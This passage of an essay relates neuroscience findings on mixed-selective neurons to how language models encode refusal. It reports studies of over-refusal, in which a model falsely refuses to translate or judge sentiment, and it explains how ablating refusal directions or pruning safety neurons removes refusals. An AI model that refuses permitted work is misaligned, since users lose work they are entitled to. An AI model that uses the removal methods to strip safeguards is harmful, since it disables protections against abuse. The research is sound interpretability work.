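Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, looked for distinct groups of neurons in the rat posterior parietal cortex, which receives many kinds of input. The rats judged the rate of a series of flashes, clicks or both, and reported their decision at one of two ports. Few neurons responded only to the rat's choice or only to the type of stimulus. Most responded to both, and the relative strength of the two responses did not sort the neurons into groups. A linear classifier could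 still easily decode either variable from the population. The population's activity also varied along different dimensions when the rat was deciding than when it was moving. Raposo and colleagues interpret this as a single network that other areas read in different ways, depending on what the animal needs.

Five years later, Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) came to the opposite conclusion in a study of rats, *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*. They found distinct types of neuron in the frontal cortex, each of which tracked one quantity relevant to a decision. This challenged the view that neurons there mix variables at random. The clearest example was the neurons that project from the orbitofrontal cortex to the striatum, a deeper structure. They carried a sustained signal of integrated value, which combines the considerations that make an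 option worth choosing.

These studies examined different areas and tasks, so both could be right. They may also differ in what they count as one variable. A neuron that tracks integrated value would look mixed if its responses were described in terms of the stimulus and the expected reward, because value depends on both. Vaccari and colleagues point out that researchers tend to call a neuron selective when the components of its preferred variable seem alike, such as two coordinates of a position, and mixed when they seem different, such as position and context. They also warn that a neuron may look pure only because the experiment varied too few variables.

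Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoided some of these differences by applying the same analysis to 43 regions of the mouse cortex. Nature published the final version, *Rarely categorical and highly separable*, in 2026. The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose mice turned a wheel to centre an image on a screen for a reward. The researchers compared the response profiles of neurons within each region (The Transmitter, *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*). Clear groups appeared only in primary sensory areas, the first parts of the cortex to receive signals from the senses, while elsewhere the profiles formed a single diffuse cloud.

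Groups did appear when the researchers pooled neurons from different regions. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, an announcement by Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that they could also identify a neuron's region from its responses with surprising accuracy. Posani compares this to a map of voters' opinions, where people in one area tend to vote alike but individual neighbours still disagree. So regions of the cortex specialise to some extent, even though most of their neurons do not.

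Posani and colleagues also measured how many ways a linear readout could divide the conditions. The score was close to its maximum in every region, including those with distinct groups of neurons. A population can therefore have distinct groups and still support flexible readouts, if the neurons within each group vary enough. This makes it hard to infer a population's dimensionality from how its neurons cluster.

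The study gives strong evidence that distinct groups are rare in the mouse cortex during this task, but not that they are rare in every species or situation. Vaccari and colleagues describe recordings from one paralysed patient's anterior intraparietal area, where separate sets of neurons represented the hand and the shoulder. Within each set, neurons mixed other variables at random, such as whether the movement was on the left or the right. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports both pure and mixed neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that compared numbers. Fusi, a senior researcher on the mouse study, told The Transmitter that neurons might also respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations.

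### The cost of high dimensionality

A representation that allows every possible division may generalise poorly. Suppose an animal learns what a colour means from circles alone and must then apply the rule to triangles. This is easy if colour changes neural activity in the same way for both shapes, but nonlinear mixing can make the change depend on the shape.

Cross-condition generalisation measures whether a neural population represents a variable in a similar way across conditions. Researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable from neural activity in some conditions, then test it in conditions left out of training. This is much harder than an ordinary test, which uses new trials from the training conditions. If a classifier trained on responses to red and blue circles can also tell red triangles from blue ones, the population represents colour in what neuroscientists call an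 abstract format.

The earlier example shows how this can fail. Let the product neuron have strength k, so that the population's activity is (A, B, kAB), and train a classifier to read A only when B is 1. The two training points are (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, k). The direction from one to the other is (1, 0, k), and a boundary halfway between them gives the rule

A is 1 if (first neuron) + k × (third neuron) > 0.5 + k²/2

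When B is 0, the third neuron is silent, so the left-hand side equals A. The rule works perfectly with k = 0.5, where the threshold is 0.625, but with k = 2 the threshold is 2.5, so the classifier always outputs 0 and is right only half the time. A classifier trained on all four conditions could decode A perfectly at either value of k.

A moderate amount of nonlinearity can therefore provide both flexibility and generalisation. With k = 0.5, the four points still do not fit in a plane, so all 16 divisions remain possible. However, the readout is more sensitive to noise. To compute "exactly one", it must give the third neuron a weight of −4, compared with −1 when k is 2, so random variation in that neuron has four times as much effect.

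Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, found such a compromise in monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the task switched without warning between two contexts, which had different rules for all four images. No single image revealed the context. After seeing how the rules had changed for one or more images, the monkeys performed above chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, so they had inferred the switch.

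Four images and two contexts give eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. One division corresponds to context, another to the expected reward and another to the correct action. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in two parts of the prefrontal cortex. They measured shattering dimensionality, defined here as the average accuracy of linear classifiers over all 35 divisions, where guessing would give 0.5. They also tested which divisions generalised across conditions.

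Just before an image appeared, the shattering dimensionality was 0.70 to 0.75 in the three areas. Classifiers could decode most divisions to some extent, but very few divisions generalised. The context and the previous trial's reward generalised best, and did so in all three areas. The previous action generalised in both prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, where a classifier could still decode it.

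Bernardi and colleagues compared these results with simulations in which the eight conditions sat at the corners of a box, so that context, reward and action each had its own perpendicular direction. They adjusted the box until the three variables generalised as well as in the recordings. The real populations still supported more divisions than the simulated boxes. Their geometry resembled a distorted box that was regular enough for important variables to generalise, while the distortion allowed many other readouts.

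The geometry also changed within a trial. After an image appeared, a classifier could still read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 per cent accuracy, but a classifier trained on some conditions no longer performed above chance on others. So a variable can be easy to read from a population without having one consistent direction.

The connection with behaviour is less certain. Cross-condition generalisation for context fell significantly on error trials, while ordinary classification accuracy did not. But the average falls were often similar in size, and the estimates for ordinary accuracy were much noisier:

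| Area | Fall in generalisation on error trials | Fall in ordinary accuracy on error trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

The result links errors to worse generalisation. It doesn't show that the monkeys still represented the context equally well when they made mistakes.

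A generalisation score can also be informative when it is below chance. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, people chased prey on a screen. A classifier trained to tell left from right using activity related to the player's own position scored 0.73 for the position of the prey being chased and 0.32 for the position of the other prey. Guessing would score 0.5, so the classifier was systematically wrong about the other prey. The neurons encoded the other prey's position along a related direction, but with left and right reversed.

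### How learning changes the geometry

The monkeys in these experiments had already learned their tasks when the recordings began. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) instead recorded from two macaques for five weeks, starting with their first session with a new rule. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape while keeping their eyes on a fixed point. Blue followed by a square, or green followed by a diamond, led to a reward, and the other two combinations did not, so the reward depended on the XOR of colour and shape. The monkeys did not have to report anything, but as they learned, they increasingly looked away early on trials that would not bring a reward.

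The researchers recorded 376 neurons and divided the sessions into four stages. At first, a classifier could read colour, shape and their XOR from the population's activity, and individual neurons combined them at random. By the last stage, it read colour and shape less accurately, but the XOR as well as before. It also became less accurate at reading the shape's width, which never affected the reward. Shattering dimensionality fell, and the share of variance along the activity's main axis rose from 47 to 58 per cent.

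By the end, the neurons' responses had moved closer to those of a model in which every neuron responds only to the XOR. Such neurons are nonlinearly mixed, but together they form a low-dimensional population, as in the two-variable example. Wójcik and colleagues show mathematically that this arrangement solves the task with the least total firing, so saving energy is one possible reason for the change.

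The XOR also generalised better across colours and shapes after learning, but it predicted the reward, so the neurons might simply have come to signal that juice was coming. A second experiment addressed this by adding two new colours, pink and khaki, that followed the same rules as blue and green. Each colour indicated which shape would bring a reward, but the monkey could not know whether it would get one until the shape appeared, so any signal before then could not be a prediction of the reward.

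At the beginning, neurons that distinguished blue from green did not consistently distinguish pink from khaki. The correlation between the two preferences was −0.15, not significantly different from zero. By the last stage it was 0.37, and a classifier trained on one pair of colours worked almost as well on the other. Its accuracy within a single pair had not changed. The monkeys' neurons had represented the meaning of the new colours from early on, but learning aligned that representation with the one they already used.

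The experimenters moved the electrodes between sessions, so each stage sampled different neurons. The results show how the population changed, but they cannot show whether individual neurons gained or lost selectivity.

Differences in training may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the high dimensionality found in 2013. The monkeys in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* were trained on one complete task from the start, and one feature was always irrelevant. In many other experiments, monkeys learn a task in parts or switch between tasks, so information that is irrelevant at first may matter later. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that a brain that must perform several conflicting tasks may keep a higher-dimensional representation. This is plausible, but they did not train the same animals both ways to test it.

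Some disagreements also arise because researchers define dimensionality differently. An essay in The Transmitter argues that the same activity can be both high-dimensional and low-dimensional, depending on what is measured. A curved sheet, for example, has two dimensions to someone moving along it but takes up three dimensions of space. Similarly, most of a neural population's variance can lie along a few axes while small variations along many others still allow a large number of linear readouts.

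### What perturbing neurons can show

Recordings show which variables a readout could extract from a population of neurons, but not which ones the brain uses. To find out, researchers have to change the neurons' activity, and mixed selectivity makes it hard to change one variable at a time.

Suppose two neurons respond as A + B and A − B, measured relative to their usual firing rates. Silencing the first leaves only A − B, which is 0 whether A and B are both 0 or both 1. The population has lost information about both variables, though the experimenter may have wanted to remove only one. If the animal then fails at a task that requires A, the experiment shows that the neuron mattered, but not that losing information about A caused the failure.

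A and B still have perpendicular directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), so removing the component along (1, 1) would erase only A. But this requires knowing how each neuron responds to both variables and controlling its firing rate, so it cannot be done by silencing whole neurons or areas.

Nonlinear mixing also makes a variable harder to erase. If three neurons respond as A, B and AB, removing the component along the first leaves (0, B, AB), and the third neuron still equals A whenever B is 1. Silencing that neuron too would erase A completely, but the population could then no longer support any decision that depends on the combination of A and B. The 2013 analysis found the same kind of remnant in real data. The task could still be decoded after the researchers removed every neuron's average response to it. They changed the data only after the recording, so the result doesn't show how the monkeys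 would have behaved without the signal.

An experiment in *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* changed the geometry of activity in a living brain by using high-frequency stimulation to interfere with signals from the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. While the animal prepared to move, activity in the cortex became higher-dimensional and cross-condition generalisation got worse. This shows that input from elsewhere in the brain helps to keep the geometry low-dimensional. The experiment does not show what would happen if one variable were missing, because the stimulation disturbed a whole pathway. Any change in movement could also have come from effects of the stimulation other than the change in geometry.

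A perturbation that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015) describe evidence from sensory areas in *Neural population coding* that a small, highly informative group of neurons can carry nearly all the information in a recorded population. Silencing a random sample of neurons might miss that group, and silencing the group might have little effect if other neurons or areas can take over.

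Neurons with a known role and known connections are better targets for silencing. For example, Hirokawa and colleagues found neurons that project to the striatum and carry a signal of integrated value. Silencing them could test whether the striatum depends on that signal. But other neurons might still represent value elsewhere in the brain, so the experiment would remove value from only one pathway.

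## Is refusal coded the way mixed-selective neurons code a task?

Refusal could be spread across neurons with mixed selectivity and still be easy to edit, because two variables can share every neuron in a population yet lie along perpendicular directions.

### Mixed neurons, separate directions

Suppose two neurons carry refusal along r = (1, 1)/√2 and topic along t = (1, −1)/√2. For a prompt with a refusal strength of 2 and a topic strength of 1, the activation is

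2r + t = (3, 1)/√2, or about (2.12, 0.71)

Both neurons respond to both variables. Silencing the first neuron leaves activations of (0, 0.71), which lowers refusal from 2 to 0.5 and changes topic from 1 to −0.5. Ablating the refusal direction r instead subtracts 2r and leaves t, so refusal falls to 0 and topic stays at 1.

Larger populations work the same way if the mixing is linear. If neuron i responds as aᵢ × refusal + bᵢ × topic, the a's give the refusal direction and the b's give the topic direction. The two directions are perpendicular when the products aᵢbᵢ add up to zero. Independent random weights centred on zero make them nearly perpendicular, and for 4,096 neurons the cosine between them would typically be about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

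### When the refusal direction depends on the topic

Nonlinear mixing makes refusal harder to edit, because its effect on a neuron then depends on the topic. Suppose refusing adds (1, 0) to the activation when the topic is fraud and (1, 0.75) when it is weapons. The second vector has length 1.25, so the cosine between the two is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Ablating the fraud direction removes the first entry, which eliminates the refusal signal for fraud but leaves (0, 0.75) for weapons, or 60 per cent of the original length.

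If two vectors have cosine c, projecting the direction of one out of the other leaves √(1 − c²) of the other's length. That is still 60 per cent at a cosine of 0.8 and 31 per cent at 0.95.

Whether the model still refuses weapons requests depends on what later layers respond to. If they respond only to the first entry, the ablation stops refusal on both topics. If they respond to the projection onto the weapons direction, (0.8, 0.6), the ablation reduces that projection from 1.25 to 0.45, leaving 1 − c², or 36 per cent, of it. Finding different directions for different topics therefore doesn't show that a single ablation will fail.

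A single MLP unit can produce this kind of mixing. Let R be 1 when the model refuses and T be 1 when the topic is weapons, and let each be 0 otherwise. A unit that computes max(0, R + T − 1) is active only when both are 1, like the product neuron described earlier. If it adds 0.75 to the second entry when active, the result is the example above.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) generalise this idea in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. Units that switch on and off divide activation space into regions, and the network applies a different linear function in each one. A direction can therefore have a consistent meaning within a region and a different one elsewhere. When they scaled up an image classifier's activation for a picture of a cougar without changing its direction, the classifier labelled the picture a cheetah. On this view, a refusal direction estimated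 from ordinary prompts may no longer represent refusal on an unfamiliar topic or under very strong steering.

### Predictions

Refusal could depend on neurons that code only refusal, that mix it linearly with other variables, or that mix it nonlinearly. The predictions below assume prompts matched for harm and wording.

| Measurement | Dedicated neurons | Linear mixing | Nonlinear mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
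| Single neurons | Some respond to refusal alone | Many respond to refusal and topic, and the effects add | The effect of refusal depends on the topic |
| Refusal directions for different topics | Parallel | Parallel | Not parallel |
| Readout trained on one topic | Works on other topics | Works on other topics | Can fail on other topics |
| Ablation of one topic's direction | Stops refusal on every topic | Stops refusal on every topic | Can leave refusal on other topics |

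Dedicated neurons and linear mixing differ only in the first row. Experiments on single neurons can distinguish the two, but the difference matters little to someone who edits directions.

### Single neurons

The hidden units of an MLP are a fairer counterpart to brain cells than the coordinates of the residual stream. Individual coordinates have no special meaning, so asking whether one of them responds only to refusal isn't informative. An MLP, however, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Rotating these units would change the model's behaviour, so a single unit, which researchers call a neuron, is more likely to mean something on its own.

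Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to detect more than 100 features in seven models, limiting each classifier to one or a few neurons. In early layers, many neurons responded to a large number of unrelated word sequences. Some neurons in middle layers seemed dedicated to one property of the text, such as whether it was Python code, though the researchers warn that existing methods can't prove this. They also note that a neuron's apparent role depends on the comparison used to find it. A neuron that separates politicians from random words may respond to people in general, while one that separates them from other people may respond to politics. Similarly, a "refusal neuron" found by comparing harmful with harmless prompts could respond to harm rather than refusal.

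An MLP neuron affects the rest of the network by adding a fixed vector w, scaled by its activation a, to the residual stream. *From Detection to Refusal*, a 2026 paper on safety training, defines a safety neuron as one whose contribution along the refusal direction r, a(w·r), is large. The same neuron contributes a(w·s) along any other direction s, so it may be important for something besides refusal.

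*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual weights in two Llama-2 chat models. The researchers scored each weight separately for its importance to refusing harmful requests and to following ordinary instructions. About 3 per cent of the weights were critical to refusal but not to ordinary instructions. Removing them eliminated most refusals and only slightly reduced the models' accuracy on ordinary tests. However, the selection excluded weights that mattered for both, so the study doesn't show how much of refusal depends on shared weights.

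Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such sharing between neurons in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They compared three 7-billion-parameter models before and after safety training. In each, they identified the 20,000 neurons (3 to 6 per cent of the total) whose activations had changed most. Copying those activations into the earlier version of the model as it wrote its replies recovered over 90 per cent of the trained model's safety score. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons had no such effect. The training method could only rescale MLP neurons, so the study can't show how much attention would contribute after ordinary training.

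Many of the key neurons for safety were also key for helpfulness, but safety and helpfulness needed different activation patterns. Imposing the helpfulness pattern on the shared neurons made safety worse, and imposing the safety pattern reduced helpfulness. This doesn't establish entanglement, because perpendicular directions would give the same result. In the two-neuron example, refusal has the pattern (1, 1) and topic has (1, −1). Setting the neurons to (1, −1) erases refusal because it overwrites the whole activation, whereas adding (1, −1) to the existing activation would leave refusal unchanged.

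In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods find the same components when the dataset changes. They applied each of four methods, including Wei and colleagues' method, to up to ten sets of harmful requests. They couldn't reproduce the method that looks for whole layers. For the others, they measured overlap by dividing the number of components found with every dataset by the number found with at least one. The overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, which they interpret as evidence against a stable safety region.

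The overlap score can be low even when the datasets have most of their neurons in common. Suppose each of ten datasets yields 100 neurons, of which 80 are common to all ten and 20 are unique to that dataset. The overlap is 80/(80 + 200), or 0.29, even though any two datasets share 80 of their 100 neurons.

That core shrank when Li and colleagues removed the components that also mattered for ordinary instructions. For the neuron-level method, the overlap between datasets fell from 0.48–0.62 to 0.14–0.19. Many of the shared components were evidently general-purpose, as one would expect if the neurons that support refusal also do other work. Each dataset covered several kinds of harm, so the comparison doesn't show whether the neurons change with the topic.

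Some neurons influence refusal far more than others. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report that one neuron can gate refusal in each of the seven models they tested. Such a neuron could still respond to things other than refusal. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) instead describes safety neurons as redundant in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, because parallel neurons compensate when researchers silence one. The two papers use different models and edits, so both could be right.

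*SafeNexus* (2026) looked for neurons that contribute to safety across several types of input. Masking these neurons markedly weakened the models' defences but had little effect on their general abilities. This suggests that part of the mechanism is shared across types of input and fairly specific to safety.

On the first row of the table, the evidence favours a population of mostly mixed neurons with a few very influential members. It doesn't distinguish linear from nonlinear mixing, because that requires measuring whether refusal changes a neuron's activity by the same amount on different topics, and these studies instead rank neurons by their importance to safety.

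### Directions for different conditions

If refusal directions estimated in different conditions aren't parallel, the mixing may be nonlinear. Joad and colleagues found that the directions for different kinds of refusal were far from parallel, but Son and colleagues computed directions from matched prompts and found them much closer to parallel.

Son and colleagues also compared the activations themselves and found that, at every layer, refused prompts of the two kinds were less alike than the answerable prompts matched to them. They conclude that shared templates don't explain the similarity of the refusal directions. The result also means that the two kinds of refusal change the activations differently enough to move them further apart, despite any change they have in common.

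Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, varied the task instead of the reason for refusing. They gave Llama-3.1-8B tasks such as translation, rephrasing and sentiment analysis, and computed a refusal direction for each. For refusals of harmful requests, one common direction captured 79.7 per cent of the set. If that figure is a share of squared length, the typical cosine between a task's direction and the common one is about 0.89. The directions would then be close to parallel, but by the formula above, ablating the common direction would still leave about 45 per cent of a typical vector's length.

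The model sometimes falsely refused to translate a sentence or judge its sentiment because the sentence was alarming. Activations at a middle layer clustered mainly by task, and these false refusals lay close to the answered prompts for the same task instead of forming their own group. Their average direction had a cosine of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests. The researchers conclude that false-refusal directions depend on the task.

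That conclusion rests on little data. All 48 false refusals in the main dataset came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis. The displacement within each task was also short, which makes its direction harder to estimate. The cosine of 0.41 doesn't require nonlinear mixing, because the direction for harmful requests includes harm as well as refusal. If the harm and refusal directions were perpendicular and the gap in harm were 2.2 times the gap in refusal, a fixed refusal direction would give the same cosine.

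Wording is another source of apparent mixing. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) studied 108 matched sets of prompts, each with three versions that differed in form. In late layers, refused prompts had higher projections onto a single difference-in-means direction than answered prompts in more than 99 per cent of comparisons, even for sets not used to estimate the direction. Yet the same direction had a cosine of about −0.6 with the difference between two of the forms. If changing the form makes the model refuse less, some overlap is unavoidable because the activations then move away from refusal. The forms were distinguishable at the first layer, but refusal became easy to read only about 30 layers later, so a large difference in form can exist without a refusal signal.

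The results for the second row of the table are mixed. Refusal directions are fairly consistent across tasks when the requests are harmful, but vary more when the reason for refusing changes. The interaction between alarming words and the prompts around them accounted for nearly a quarter of the effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which is more direct evidence of some nonlinear mixing.

### Generalisation across conditions

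Refusal readouts often work in conditions they weren't trained on. A refusal direction found in common languages usually separates harmful from harmless prompts in less common ones, and the direction Foo and Lee found in audio models affected kinds of harm they had left out. Both results favour a consistent direction but don't rule out moderate nonlinear mixing.

The fraud and weapons example shows why. A classifier trained on fraud uses only the first entry and works perfectly on weapons. One trained on weapons gives the entries weights of 1 and 0.75. Its threshold is halfway between the scores of refused and answered prompts, at (1 + 0.75²)/2, or 0.78. A refused fraud request scores 1, which is above the threshold, so this classifier also works perfectly on fraud. Yet ablating the fraud direction leaves 60 per cent of the weapons signal.

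With k in place of 0.75, the threshold becomes (1 + k²)/2. This exceeds 1 when k is greater than 1, or equivalently when the cosine is below 0.71. The weapons classifier then misses every fraud refusal, while the fraud classifier still works on weapons.

Son and colleagues' probes showed a similar asymmetry, transferring well from safety refusals to knowledge refusals but poorly in the other direction. Knowledge refusals may contain most of the safety-refusal signal, plus a component of their own that dominates probes trained on them. The asymmetry could also arise because one signal is stronger than the other.

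Neuroscientists usually combine cross-condition generalisation with a parallelism score, which measures how consistent a variable's direction is from one condition to another. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) applied both measures to Llama and Qwen models. The models played a text game similar to the one Bernardi and colleagues gave to monkeys. The models had to respond "left" or "right" to nonsense words, and all the correct answers reversed from time to time without warning. In some sessions, a model made one mistake and then answered correctly for words it hadn't yet seen under the new rule. In others, it relearned each word separately.

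The sessions with inference showed a more consistent geometry. Training on sequences from the game raised the parallelism score by about 33 per cent and generalisation by about 13 per cent. When Zeng and Wang instead trained the higher layers directly towards that geometry, inference became 2.7 times as common. The way a model encodes a variable can therefore differ between sessions and change with training. An equivalent experiment on refusal would cross it with topic and harm to separate their effects. A high parallelism score would then be much stronger evidence for a fixed refusal direction than success on new prompts of the usual kinds.

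### Ablation across conditions

The fourth row matters most for editing a model, but the measured directions predict the result of an edit poorly. Gemma's directions for general harmful requests and incomplete requests had a cosine of 0.13. If later layers responded to each direction separately, ablating the first would leave 1 − 0.13², or 98 per cent, of the projection onto the second. Yet when Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction, Gemma stopped refusing about two thirds of the incomplete requests.

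Maskey and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. If the directions for harmful requests and false refusals have a cosine of 0.41, ablating the first would leave 83 per cent of the projection onto the second. Yet ablating it reduced false refusals from 55 to 25 per cent, and refusals of harmful requests from 65 to 20 per cent. The researchers stress that the edit removed more correct refusals than false ones, but the two effects are surprisingly similar for directions that supposedly differ so much.

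Both results suggest that later layers respond to something the different refusals have in common. But Joad and colleagues seem to have used different safety directions in different experiments, so the one they ablated here may not be the one with the cosine of 0.13. Also, if most prompts lie just above the threshold for refusing, losing even a small share of the signal could stop a refusal.

After the same safety ablation, Llama and Qwen refused 11 to 49 per cent of the prompts about missing capabilities or information. The researchers had chosen those prompts because Gemma refused them, so we don't know how many Llama and Qwen would have refused without the ablation.

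Steering differently for each task can work better, and Maskey and colleagues eliminated false refusals this way. Nonlinear mixing would produce this result, though their method differs from ordinary ablation in more than its choice of direction. Refusals of harmful requests also fell from 65 to 30 per cent, so the task-specific signal wasn't separate from the general one.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a similar mixture across seven categories of harm. Some latents were shared across categories, but editing the latents linked to refusal affected some categories more than others. The paper suggests that refusal may follow intermediate judgments, such as whether something is legal and what its consequences would be.

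A shared component plus a variable one would explain most of these findings. In the notation of the example, refusal adds (1, k), where k is small for most harmful requests and larger when the reason for refusing changes. Ablating the first entry would stop most safety refusals and some of the others. Such a code is nonlinear, but much less so than the monkeys' prefrontal activity in the 2013 study, which supported nearly every possible division of the conditions.

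### Superposition is not mixed selectivity

Writers on interpretability often discuss superposition and mixed selectivity together. Black and colleagues equate neurons having several meanings with mixed selectivity, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) presents superposition and mixed selectivity as parallel concepts. Gurnee and colleagues instead compare superposition to sparse coding, another idea from neuroscience, in which a small subset of neurons encodes each feature.

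Shi and colleagues distinguish superposition from mixed selectivity by purpose. Nonlinear mixing spreads a few variables over more dimensions so that a readout can respond to their combinations. Superposition packs many features into fewer dimensions and is useful only if the network can still recover them. Mixing can therefore increase a population's dimensionality while making the original variables harder to recover. They cite a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma in which one form of mixing harmed recovery more than cutting the neurons' response strength in half did.

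Mixed selectivity and superposition also assume different kinds of variable. In the monkey experiments, every trial had a first object, a second object and a task, whereas superposition works best when most features are absent. Suppose three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart, and each has strength 1 when active. If only the first is active, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the features perfectly. If the first two are active, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its true strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as if none were.

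Refusal involves both kinds of variable. Every request has a language and a grammatical form, and most have a topic, much as every trial in a neuroscience experiment has a value for each task variable. But any particular danger is absent from most requests. Comparing refused and answered requests across a few common topics could show whether the refusal direction changes between topics. This test would probably miss an overlap between refusal and a rare feature, because the feature might not occur in any of the prompts.

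The low participation ratio of a model's activations just before its reply can't be compared directly with the high dimensionality of the monkeys' neurons, because the two figures come from different measures.

### What researchers can edit

In the 2013 monkey study, researchers had to combine neurons from separate recordings into one population. In an open model, researchers can record every unit on the same prompt as often as they like, then rerun the prompt with one component changed. They can also ablate a chosen direction exactly, whereas silencing cells or stimulating a pathway in a brain is much less precise.

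Only with the right experiments does this access allow stronger claims. Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims about a feature: (1) an activation contains information about it, (2) a given kind of readout can recover it, (3) its direction has been identified, (4) a reconstruction of the activation can replace the original, (5) editing the feature changes behaviour through the proposed pathway, and (6) the account predicts the results of new interventions. Neural recordings mostly support the first two. Ablating refusal is evidence for the fifth, although a change in behaviour doesn't by itself show which pathway caused it.

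If refusal and topic are mixed nonlinearly, the refusal direction should depend on the request's topic. To test this, researchers could take two refused requests that differ only in topic, estimate a refusal direction for each topic from other prompts, and swap the topic components of the two requests' activations. After the swap, the ablation that works best on each request should change if topic determines the refusal direction, and stay the same if the direction is fixed.

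## Can refusal be removed without changing anything else?

A model could store refusal along the same direction for every topic and still use part of that direction for other features. Removing the direction would then weaken those features too, by an amount that depends on how much they overlap with it and how later layers use them.

### What an overlapping feature loses

Suppose an activation contains refusal with strength g along r and a second feature with strength f along s. Both directions have length one, and the cosine between them is c:

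x = g r + f s

The projection onto s is f + cg, because refusal adds some interference. Ablation subtracts the component along r, which is g + cf, and leaves

x′ = f(s − c r)

s·x′ = f(1 − c²)

The feature therefore keeps 91 per cent of its strength at a cosine of 0.3 and 64 per cent at 0.6. The loss is larger on prompts that the model would refuse. With c = 0.3 and f = 1, the projection falls from 1 to 0.91 when the refusal signal g is 0, but from 1.3 to 0.91 when g is 1.

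Removing several perpendicular directions subtracts each one's squared cosine with the feature from 1. If five directions each have a cosine of 0.3 with the feature, 1 − 5 × 0.09 = 0.55 remains. This matters for the newer models in which ablating one direction leaves most refusals in place.

Removing a random direction does almost no damage to other features. In 4,096 dimensions, the direction's squared cosine with any given feature is typically about 1/4096, so the feature keeps 99.98 per cent of its strength. Superposition increases the number of features that could be damaged. The squared cosines between one direction and m features in n dimensions add up to m/n, averaged over all directions. With 16 times as many features as dimensions, the average total is 16, which could come from a tiny overlap with every feature, or from a cosine of 0.3 with about 178 of them and no overlap with the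 rest.

The factor 1 − c² applies if later layers read the feature along s itself, but they may read it along a different direction. In an earlier example, a model wrote "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), and the readout (1, −0.75) recovered "cat" perfectly. Ablating the "happy" direction turns (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48). The projection onto the original "cat" direction falls to 0.64, but the readout still gives 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so a later layer using that readout would still recover "cat" perfectly. Overlap between directions means that ablation may damage other features, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

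### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) derives the smallest edit that hides a concept from every linear classifier. The paper proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same average activation. A linear function's average over a class equals its value at the class's average activation, so when those activations match, the function gives every class the same average score.

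Subtracting the full component along the difference in means, d, makes the averages equal, so directional ablation already meets this condition for the prompts and layer used to estimate d. Many other edits meet it too. LEACE is the one that moves the activations least on average. For two classes, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − d × w·(x − m) / (w·d)

where m is the overall average and w is d adjusted for how much the activations vary. If the coordinates vary independently within each class, w is proportional to d with each entry divided by that coordinate's variance. Setting w = d instead gives ordinary ablation, measured from the average.

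Suppose d is (1, 1), the first coordinate has a variance of 9 because it also encodes topic, and the second has a variance of 1. Then w is proportional to (1, 9). For a prompt that differs from the average by (3, 0), probably because of its topic, ordinary ablation gives (1.5, −1.5) and LEACE gives (2.7, −0.3). Both edits remove the whole difference between the class averages, but LEACE keeps most of the topic signal.

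After a linear edit, nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept. If refused prompts lie at −1 and +1 on some axis and answered prompts lie at 0, both averages are 0 and no linear classifier can separate the two groups, but squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly. Every MLP in a language model is nonlinear, so later layers could in principle use what the edit leaves behind. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information is intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

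An edit that moves activations only a small distance can still have a large effect. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of several language models and measured how many bits the models needed to encode each byte of text. LLaMA 7B needed 0.69 bits before the edit and 0.69 after they erased random subspaces of the same size. It needed 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after an older method that ignores correlations between features. A model that predicted tokens only from their overall frequency would need 2.90. The rise to 1.73 suggests that the model relies heavily on part of speech, while the further rise to 3.24 probably comes from damage to other features.

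If a model performs worse on a task after an ablation meant to remove refusal, the task may have needed refusal, or the ablation may have removed something else.

### Erasing refusal when it goes with harm

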